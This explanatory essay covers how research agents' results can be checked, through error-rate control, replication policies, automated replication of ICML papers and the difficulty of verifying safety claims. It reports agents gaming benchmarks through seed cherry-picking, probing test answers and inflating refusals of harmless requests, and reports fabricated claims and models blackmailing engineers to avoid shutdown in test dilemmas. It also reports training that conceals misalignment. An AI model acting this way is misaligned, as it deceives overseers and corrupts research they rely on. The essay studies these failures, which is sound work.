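Preregistering each experiment does not limit how many experiments an agent registers. If an agent preregisters 2,000 tests of false hypotheses at the 5% level, about 100 will produce statistically significant preregistered findings by chance.

When running many tests, statisticians usually control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all reported findings. Older methods require all the results before any can be accepted, while online methods allow a decision after each test, which suits agents that keep generating hypotheses. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) names language-model agents among the possible users.

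Sargsyan uses an online method called LORD, which treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test spends some of it, and each finding earns some back. A finding counts only if its p-value is no higher than the threshold for that test:

threshold for test t = γ(t) × W + (α − W) × the sum of γ(t − s) over all earlier findings s

Here α is the target rate of 5%, W is the starting budget of 0.5%, and γ is a fixed series of weights that adds up to 1 and starts at about 0.054. The threshold for the first test is therefore 0.054 × 0.005, or about 0.00027. Sargsyan illustrates the method with five possible improvements to a program that classifies wines:

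| Test | p-value | Threshold | Accepted by LORD | Accepted at a fixed 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No | No |

LORD raises its significance threshold after each finding and then lowers it again. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 41% of findings were false with a fixed threshold of 0.05, compared with about 1% with LORD. However, LORD misses more real effects. An agent needs about two and a half times as much data to detect an effect as reliably at a threshold of 0.00027 as at 0.05. A store should therefore record a failed test as "not established" rather than as a dead end.

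LORD's guarantee also assumes that the p-values of false hypotheses are independent of the others. An agent that tests many similar ideas on the same data breaks this assumption. Methods that use e-values, another measure of evidence, can avoid the assumption. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 when there is no effect, so its chance of reaching 20 in that case is at most 5%.

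An e-value can work like the winnings from a fair bet. Suppose agent B compares two designs on new images, one at a time, counting only images that exactly one design classifies correctly. B starts with 1 and multiplies by 1.2 each time design 1 is correct and by 0.8 each time design 2 is. If the designs are equally good, B gains nothing on average. If design 1 is correct in 65 of 100 comparisons, the e-value is about 57, which is strong evidence that design 1 is better. If it is correct in 60, the e-value is only 7.5, although this result would be significant in an ordinary test.

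B can check the e-value after every image and stop at any time without raising the error rate above 5%. Stopping an ordinary test at the first significant result would push the error rate above that level. For a sequence of hypotheses, *SCORE* (2026) describes the rule of accepting a finding when its e-value is at least 1 divided by that test's threshold. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes POPPER, a system that uses e-values to test a single hypothesis through a series of narrower ones.

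The platform should keep the error budget as well as the log. Otherwise, an agent could start a new session with a fresh budget whenever the old one ran low. Each statistical test must also be valid. If agent D's code lets test examples into the training data, D's p-values will be too low even if it registers the plan, reports every run and stays within the budget.

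## Should a result be replicated before others may use it?

Someone else has to replicate a result to find a fault in the experiment, because preregistration does not reveal it. A store's rules can set when that replication happens. Under a gate, no agent may use a result until another agent has replicated it. Under replication on demand, results enter the store marked as unverified, and agents replicate only those that others want to use. Replication on demand usually takes much less work, and it can protect users almost as well if they wait for the replication before relying on a result.

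### Replicating only what attracts interest

*Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2020) makes the main argument for replication on demand. Lewandowsky and Oberauer simulated a community that runs 100 experiments, where 9% of the possible effects are real. With a power of 0.8 and a 5% significance threshold, the experiments produce about 12 significant results on average, of which 7 are real and 5 are false.

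Under the gate, researchers replicate all 12 results before publishing. Under the other policy, they publish all 12 and replicate only the roughly 10% that attract the most interest, which saves about ten experiments. The community confirms the same number of interesting real effects under both policies, because the second skips only replications of results that the community would have ignored. The gate required about 10% more experiments in exploratory research and nearly 40% more when a good theory guided the search. When researchers also had to replicate null results, it required at least 50% more.

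The saving persisted when Lewandowsky and Oberauer raised the rate of false positives to 20% to imitate selective analysis. It disappears only if all results are equally interesting. Fraud did more harm, because when researchers declared every first result significant, others had to run more replications and more false findings passed replication by chance.

However, the simulation counts only experiments. In it, a false result that nobody replicates does no harm, because nobody builds on it. Lewandowsky and Oberauer recognise that other researchers may believe unreplicated findings, so they propose publishing them provisionally, with a ban on citation and media coverage for a period such as a year. Researchers who replicate a finding successfully become coauthors. If a replication fails, the finding is publicly withdrawn and the replicators are credited. If nobody tries to replicate it,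 its publication becomes permanent, with a note that it attracted no interest. The ban is also a gate, but it restricts use instead of publication.

### When reuse takes minutes

Relying on unreplicated results becomes more dangerous when reuse speeds up more than replication does. If a finding gains one user a month and takes a year to replicate, 12 users rely on it before the outcome is known. The number is still 12 if the finding gains one user every five minutes and takes an hour to replicate. Reuse is likely to speed up more than replication in research that needs long computations, because an agent can adopt a learning rate in seconds but must still train networks to test it.

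A year's ban would make little sense for agents, but a store could stop them from using a result as a premise for as long as one test takes. They could still read the unverified result and take ideas from it immediately. The first agent that needed it as a premise would trigger the replication and work on something else in the meantime. An agent that could not wait could use the result at its own risk, and the store would record the dependency so that it could flag the agent's work if the test failed.

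Lewandowsky and Oberauer also assumed that a result's popularity is unrelated to its truth. If agents prefer the methods with the highest scores, popular results may be wrong more often than others. Each replication on demand would then be more likely to catch an error, but letting agents use results before they are replicated would also do more damage.

### Which of 1,000 results to test

Suppose a store holds 1,000 results, of which 10% are wrong. Ten results are used by 50 studies each, 100 by three, 200 by one, and 690 by none, for a total of 1,000 uses. A replication takes one unit of resources and always gives the right answer, and a wrong result spoils every study that uses it. Errors are equally common among popular and unpopular results. Without replication, 100 studies would be spoiled on average. The table compares the total resources spent on replications and lost to spoiled studies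 under six policies.

| Results tested before use | Replications | Spoiled studies | Total cost if a spoiled study costs 1 unit | Total cost if it costs 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 110 at random | 110 | 89 | 199 | 1,890 |
| The 10 most used | 10 | 50 | 60 | 1,010 |
| The 110 most used | 110 | 20 | 130 | 510 |
| All that have any users | 310 | 0 | 310 | 310 |

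Ten well-chosen replications prevent 50 spoiled studies, while 110 random ones prevent only 11. Requiring replication before use is never the most efficient policy here, because it spends 690 units on replicating results that nobody uses. If spoiled studies waste few resources, this policy uses ten times as many resources in total as doing no replications.

A replication is worth its cost if:

error rate × number of users × cost of a spoiled study > cost of the replication

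If 10% of results are wrong and a spoiled study wastes as much work as one replication takes, replicating a result before release saves work on average only when the result will have more than ten users. If a spoiled study wastes 20 times as much, perhaps because further work builds on it, replication is worthwhile even for a single user.

These figures are averages, and there is a 35% chance that none of the ten most used results is wrong, in which case testing them prevents nothing. A testing rate of 1% is also far below the rate at which the threshold theorems guarantee that errors die out, so errors would persist, mostly in results with few users.

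No one can know in advance how many studies will use a result, but the store can count requests for it. If the store starts a replication at the tenth request and makes that requester and all later ones wait for the outcome, nine studies use each popular result untested. This still requires only ten replications, but spoils 59 studies on average instead of the 50 in the table. If agents do not wait, all fifty studies that use a popular result may have started before the replication ends.

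Random tests are still useful for estimating the error rate, which is needed to decide how many users justify a replication. Testing only the popular results in a store reveals little about the others.

### What each test can expose

Different tests detect different errors. The simplest test is to rerun the code. A tester can also change the random seeds, score the trained network on new data, or have another model reimplement the method from its description.

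| Error | Rerun | New seeds | New data | New implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent invented the score | Found, unless the code prints it | Found | Found | Found |
| The agent reported only its luckiest run | Missed | Found | Sometimes found | Found if it uses several seeds |
| Test examples leaked into training | Missed | Missed | Found | Usually found |
| The code does not do what the text describes | Missed | Missed | Missed | Usually found |
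| The result relies on a false claim from the store | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found only if the tester does not rely on it too |

If the code itself prints an invented score, new seeds produce exactly the same number, and the lack of variation should arouse suspicion.

Testing on new data reveals a leak only if the original code never handles that data. Agent D's code let test examples into the training data, and it would do the same with a new dataset. The tester therefore has to score the already trained network on examples that Agent D's code has never handled.

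A new implementation is the strongest of the four tests, but it can repeat an inherited error. If an agent writes new code for B's comparison of two network designs but still takes the learning rate of 0.003 from the store, it will confirm B's false claim. The tester should vary the premises as well as the code. None of the four tests catches a conclusion that claims more than a correct result supports.

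A store could require a rerun and a few new seeds for every result whose experiments take little compute, and require new data and new implementations only for results in demand. This would remove most invented scores early, which matters because fraud made replication on demand use more resources in the simulation.

### What automated replication achieves now

In July 2026, the research-review company SAI tested the 168 papers selected for talks at ICML, less than 1% of the conference's submissions. Its AI system downloaded code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the papers' claims. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) reports that, of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, the system reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 and more than 80% in only 8. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the same two counts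 but for 105 completed attempts.

Many of the claims that were not reproduced were not contradicted either. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, but this rose to between 42% and 50% when SAI excluded experiments that did not run, stopped early or needed more powerful hardware. Some code lacked files or relied on outdated software, and four papers needed models that their providers had withdrawn. Other failures did contradict the papers. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a base model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%.

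Full replication can also be expensive. 机器之心 reports SAI's estimate that rerunning a whole paper would cost about $8,900 at the median, more than $100,000 each for 17 papers, and nearly $2.2 million for one. If each user of a result risked only $3, the cost of an AgentRxiv paper, and 10% of results were wrong, an $8,900 replication would need nearly 30,000 users to be worthwhile. It would often make more sense to replicate only the claim that others need, or to test it on a smaller scale.

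Missing code often hinders replication. Of the conference papers that Iversen and colleagues audited, only 8% had code for every result the agent traced. A store for research agents could avoid this by refusing results submitted without code.

In a larger effort, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and alphaXiv invited anyone with a coding agent to reproduce papers accepted at ICML 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. By comparison, *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers for the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which is oriented toward humans.

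An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the examined papers, full reproduction in 266 (12%), and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Important errors included a flawed theorem about robustness and a program that optimised a different quantity from the one in the paper's theory. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections, but later review showed that some of the supposed falsifications were wrong.

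Hugging Face's rules gave two points for either a full reproduction or a full falsification, so participants had no reason to prefer a favourable result. A small-scale "toy" test earned one point, which encouraged some weak attempts. In one logbook, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, an agent gave a model ten mathematics problems and expected two points for toy-scale tests. It justified this by saying that most language-model papers claim some improvement in accuracy, reasoning or efficiency, a justification that would fit almost any paper.

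Despite its name, *MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures whether agents can write a sound paper about a known result. It gave six research systems descriptions of eight award-winning ICML papers from 2025. The systems produced 45 manuscripts, 37 of which were long enough for automated review, and the automated reviewers accepted 10. Human experts found fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their evaluations of these 10. The cheapest system did better with the human experts than the most expensive one, which used 38 times as much input text.

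The systems ran on old models such as GPT-4o, so the 59% is weak evidence about current agents. The test's descriptions also included the original papers' key findings, so an agent could write down the expected answer without obtaining it. To prevent this, a store should give a replicating agent the claim's question and method, and reveal the reported numbers only after the agent has deposited its own.

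Agents have improved at replicating papers. In 2025, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues reported in *PaperBench* that the best agent scored only 21% at replicating ICML papers from scratch. In the newer *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a coding agent replicated four papers three times each and matched all 158 targets it had recorded. Repeated runs on the same paper still differed in how they divided it into claims and in how closely their numbers matched the paper's.

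### When the replicator is at fault

A failed replication does not prove that the original result is wrong. The published description may leave out necessary details. In *Replicability of simulation studies for the investigation of statistical methods*, trained teams tried to recreate eight well-known simulations from the published text. Some of their results matched the originals almost perfectly, but other articles did not contain enough information to implement any of their simulations. In the ICML challenge, agents could also replace a commercial model with a similar open one, so the substitute might have caused a failure.

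The outcome of a replication also depends on how much the agent repairs the code. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs a paper's code with a fixed limit on repairs. An agent that repairs too little gives up on a sound result because of a missing file, while one that repairs too much may change the method, as the AgentRxiv agents did when they deleted the core of a method to remove an error message.

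A replication can also be too small to reliably detect an effect. *The N-Pact Factor* gives the example of a study with 32 people in each of two groups, which would detect a real, medium-sized difference between the groups only about half the time.

Suppose 10% of results are wrong, and a replication fails for 95% of the wrong ones but also for 20% of the sound ones. After one failure, the chance that the result is wrong rises from 10% to only 35%. A second independent failure raises it to 71%. A single success is more informative than a single failure. It lowers the chance from 10% to 0.7%, or to only about 7% if the replicating agent repeats half of the original agents' errors.

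Requiring each result in the store of 1,000 to pass this test once would keep out 95 wrong results and 180 sound ones. Researchers should therefore treat a result that fails once as unsettled and test it again, rather than withdraw it.

The replicator can locate the fault by starting with the original code and data, then changing one thing at a time. If the original code does not produce the reported numbers, the replicator should check its own setup first. If the result holds with new seeds but not with a new implementation, one of the two programs probably contains a mistake or the description of the method is incomplete.

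### How to show a disputed result

Disputes are common when many agents test the same claims. Abid reports that 242 papers in the ICML challenge had conflicting results from independent teams. A reader replying to ProCreations, a participant second on the leaderboard, counted 405 claims that the judge had marked verified in one logbook and falsified in another. More than half of ProCreations' 267 falsifications were of claims that another agent had verified.

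One of these claims was a mathematical statement about a quantity α that could be as high as 2/3. ProCreations found that the statement failed when α was exactly 2/3. The other agent mostly tested values from 0.1 to 0.5, where the statement held, and dismissed a failure at 0.66 as slow convergence. The judge accepted both reports because each agent had evidence for the values it had tested. Narrowing the claim in the store to the values where it holds could settle this dispute.

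A store should therefore show what each test covered, not just how many passed. Agent A's claim about the learning rate might have this record:

```
Claim A-1    0.003 is the best learning rate for this network.
Status       Disputed. Do not use as a premise.
Tests        E   Same code, same seeds      0.003 better
             J   Same code, 10 new seeds    0.001 better
             K   New code, 1 seed per rate  0.003 better
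Next test    New code, 10 seeds per rate
Users        B-1, C-1, D-1: unsettled
```

A majority vote of the three tests would accept A's false claim, two to one. But E only repeated A's lucky run, and K could easily have had a lucky run too. Only J's test could reliably expose the error.

The store should also distinguish a failed test from one that nobody could complete. If a paper's experiment requires a model that has been withdrawn, more attempts at the same experiment will not settle the claim. An agent that wants to use the claim has to test it with a model that is still available.

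## Are safety results harder to check than capability results?

Research agents now work both on making AI models more capable and on making them safer. Much of the safety work is alignment research, which tries to make models do what people intend. Some researchers argue that unverified reuse will do more harm in safety research than in capability research. The argument has four steps:

1. Errors come to light sooner if using a result also tests it.
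2. Using a capability result usually tests it. If a paper reports a faster training method, anyone who adopts the method can time the next training run.
3. Using a safety result often doesn't test it. If a paper reports that a training method removes deception, a model that has only learned to deceive more skilfully will look just as honest to the people who adopt the method.
4. A wrong safety result will therefore survive longer in a shared store, and more work will come to depend on it.

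In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that researchers cannot safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. Researchers must instead rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results show about the model they care about. In most fields, later work corrects a misjudgment, but in alignment the correction may come only after a company has deployed a misaligned model.

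### From proof checkers to opinions

Fields differ greatly in how well they can test a claim. Ding and colleagues rank the available checks on an eight-rung ladder. A check ranks higher if passing it is better evidence that a claim is true, and if an agent would find it harder to pass with a false claim. The last column below gives one way a false claim could still pass each check.

| Rung | Check | Typical use | How a false claim could pass |
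|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof checker | Theorem proving | The formal statement differs from the announced one |
| 2 | Running code against tests or unseen data | Coding agents | A wrong mechanism happens to give the right number |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | Robotic laboratories | The agent misinterprets a correct measurement |
| 4 | Comparison with cited sources | Literature reviews | The source is wrong |
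| 5 | Learned scoring model or other proxy | Tasks without an exact test | The agent finds answers that the scorer overrates |
| 6 | Human experts | People working with AI | The experts adopt the agent's framing |
| 7 | Other agents or their logs | Teams of agents | The agents share the mistake |
| 8 | A language model's own judgment | Automated judging | The model favours its own kind of answer |

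Timing a training run is a check on the second rung. A claim that a model is honest usually depends on checks in the lower half of the ladder, because another model scores the answers or experts judge what the scores mean. Most research by language-model agents also relies mainly on rungs 4 to 8. Ding and colleagues cite a finding that scores agree much less with the truth when a program cannot verify them.

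The ladder ranks only the quality of checks, but there is some evidence that fields with better checks also correct their errors sooner. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, reviewed 1,250 papers on AI systems that help to improve themselves, and observed that demonstrated improvement was greatest where checks were strongest. Bowkis and colleagues contrast physics, where experiments have often overturned wrong ideas, with psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. These comparisons are loose, since the fields differ in many other ways. Good experiments do not guarantee quick correction either. Physicists believed in the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, for much of the nineteenth century.

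### A checked proof of a different statement

Torres reports a case from November 2026 in which a checked proof covered less than the announced theorem. OpenAI had posted a preprint on how fast a computer can multiply two n × n matrices. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and the preprint's theorem states that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. The theorem allows calculations that use division, but the accompanying proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, covers only calculations that don't.

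This gap does not affect the claim that 9/4 is achievable, because an algorithm that never divides is still allowed when division is permitted. It does affect the claim that nothing faster exists, because a proof about algorithms without division does not rule out a faster one that divides. Long-known methods for removing divisions may close the gap, but the checked proof does not include that step. An agent that searched a store for machine-checked theorems could easily assume the whole theorem had been checked.

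People still have to compare the two statements. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers, exists only as Lean code. Torres reports that three mathematicians have proposed a public project to validate it and produce a readable version.

Safety tests have a similar gap between what they measure and what researchers claim, and it is usually wider. A benchmark can establish that a model gives fewer deceptive answers to a particular set of prompts, but no benchmark score establishes the much broader claim that a training method removes deception.

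### When training fixes only the test

Anthropic has published a clear example of this gap. In 2025, it reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well, which cut its rate of misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data cut it to about 1%.

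However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those dilemmas.

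In a shared store, the claim that this training cuts misbehaviour from 22% to 1% would pass a reproduction, and probably also a replication with new dilemmas of the same kind. If other agents then used the method and ran the same test, each success would look like further confirmation.

The same study found training that did carry over to other situations. In one dataset, the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. A model trained on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it did better in an audit. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

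Researchers can test safety results, but someone has to design a test that differs from the training. A capability researcher who times a training run tests the method in the course of using it.

### Do automated researchers' safety results hold up elsewhere?

Two experiments had agents do alignment research while sharing their findings. In the earlier one, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 exchanged results and code through a forum. Their problem was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, much as people may one day have to supervise models smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

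PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is 60% accurate, a student trained on correct labels reaches 80% and the new method reaches 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75.

On a task of predicting which chat responses people prefer, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods, including the best one, on other tasks. Both worked for mathematics, but only the best one worked for code. When they tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

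The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score highest. Others changed their answer to a single test question and watched whether the score rose, to learn the correct answer. On the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data even passed a test on data from a different source or difficulty level, a check researchers often use to catch such shortcuts.

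In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, such as deception and jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules). Five agents worked on each problem and shared a forum and a leaderboard. They had to improve three to five benchmarks at once and wrote up each method before seeing its result. The top method for every problem also improved a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers chose for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the problem in Petri, an audit in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving.

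These results held up better than those of the earlier study, and using several benchmarks seems to be part of the reason. When a team optimised for only one benchmark of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the data a model reads, it closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. The gap shrank by 2% on one similar benchmark the team had not seen and grew by 12% on another.

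A higher score across several benchmarks did not always mean a safer model. In the deception task, the untrained model scored 7.5 on Petri, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 and the winning method scored 5.7, so the winner was not measurably safer. A method near the bottom had slightly improved the benchmarks but scored 8.1, worse than no training. In another experiment, agents got their highest scores by making a model refuse more harmless requests, and only a separate test for this kept those methods from winning.

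Sharing may have helped the agents, which closed 23% of the gap on one problem with the forum and 17% without it. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs varied by more than the difference between them. Neither experiment was designed to trace a mistake from one agent's work into another's.

The later study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The newer title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fairly describes what the agents achieved. Anthropic also acknowledges that audits are only proxies for real misalignment and that the study did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

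### Capability results can mislead too

Using a capability result does not always test it. Agents B, C and D all relied on Agent A's capability claim about the learning rate without discovering that it was false. Someone who adopts a supposedly faster training method learns how long the new run takes, but not how long the old method would have taken. Benchmark gains can also be illusory, as they largely were in InnovationEval when agents submitted only their best runs.

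Capability researchers also follow false leads. In 2023, two influential papers had language models criticise and revise their own answers. Later work found that models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. By 2026, according to Chen, Wang and Qu, almost every new system of this kind used an outside signal, such as the result of running code. Researchers had built on a weak idea but changed course within about three years, probably in part because many reasoning problems have known answers.

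Some safety work does have clear metrics. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that lowers a model's measured failure rates for jailbreaks, political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Attackers also keep testing jailbreak defences once they are in use. But a clear metric is not enough, since *Teaching Claude Why* also reported a clear number, a fall from 22% to 1%.

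The asymmetry therefore depends more on the particular claim than on the field:

| Claim | Does using it test it? |
|---|---|
| This training method is 30% faster | Only if the user also times the old method |
| 0.003 is the best learning rate | Only if the user tries other rates |
| This defence stops jailbreaks | Partly, because attackers keep trying |
| This training removes deception | Rarely, because successful deception goes unnoticed |
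| This model is safe to deploy | Yes, but perhaps only by causing harm |

Safety research has more claims like the last two, so the argument holds for an important part of the field. It is much weaker for work on failures that people can easily provoke and recognise.

### Can researchers automate alignment safely?

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, largely accepts that safety results are harder to check than capability results, but thinks there is "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He distinguishes research aimed at improving a number, "normal science" that tests hypotheses by experiment, and conceptual research that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Capability research has many numbers to improve. Much of alignment research is normal science, but some is conceptual, such as working out how a future model might become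 dangerous or whether a safety plan makes sense.

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental alignment research. Alignment researchers can inspect a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed, often with less computing power than capability experiments need. Flattery and cheating by agents also hold back capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to solve them. Automated researchers could then improve the methods for judging conceptual work. For example, they could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach those results.

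The stakes of a mistake still differ. Carlsmith notes that a company can try again after a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if the argument that a powerful model is safe turns out to be wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues are more pessimistic, even assuming that no agent deliberately sabotages the research. An agent may make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For instance, it might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that researchers are looking for scheming.

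A set of correct experiments can also lead to a wrong conclusion about safety. If ten studies rely on the same false assumption, they can all miss the same danger. The experiments alone cannot show how likely a shared false assumption is, so someone has to judge that.

Errors could also spread through metrics. People still choose most of the metrics that agents optimise. Once agents invent their own, a flaw in one metric will affect every study that uses it, and those studies will look successful because they improve the flawed score. A store should therefore treat a safety metric as a claim that all those studies depend on, and someone should test it before agents optimise it.

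The people who build automated alignment researchers share some of this concern. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because some failures may appear only during days of autonomous work and observing them would take many long runs. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to shift from proposing and running experiments to designing good evaluations.

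Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which one team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another would search for them with the help of agents. The errors the second team missed would indicate which kinds of mistake could enter a safety assessment unnoticed.
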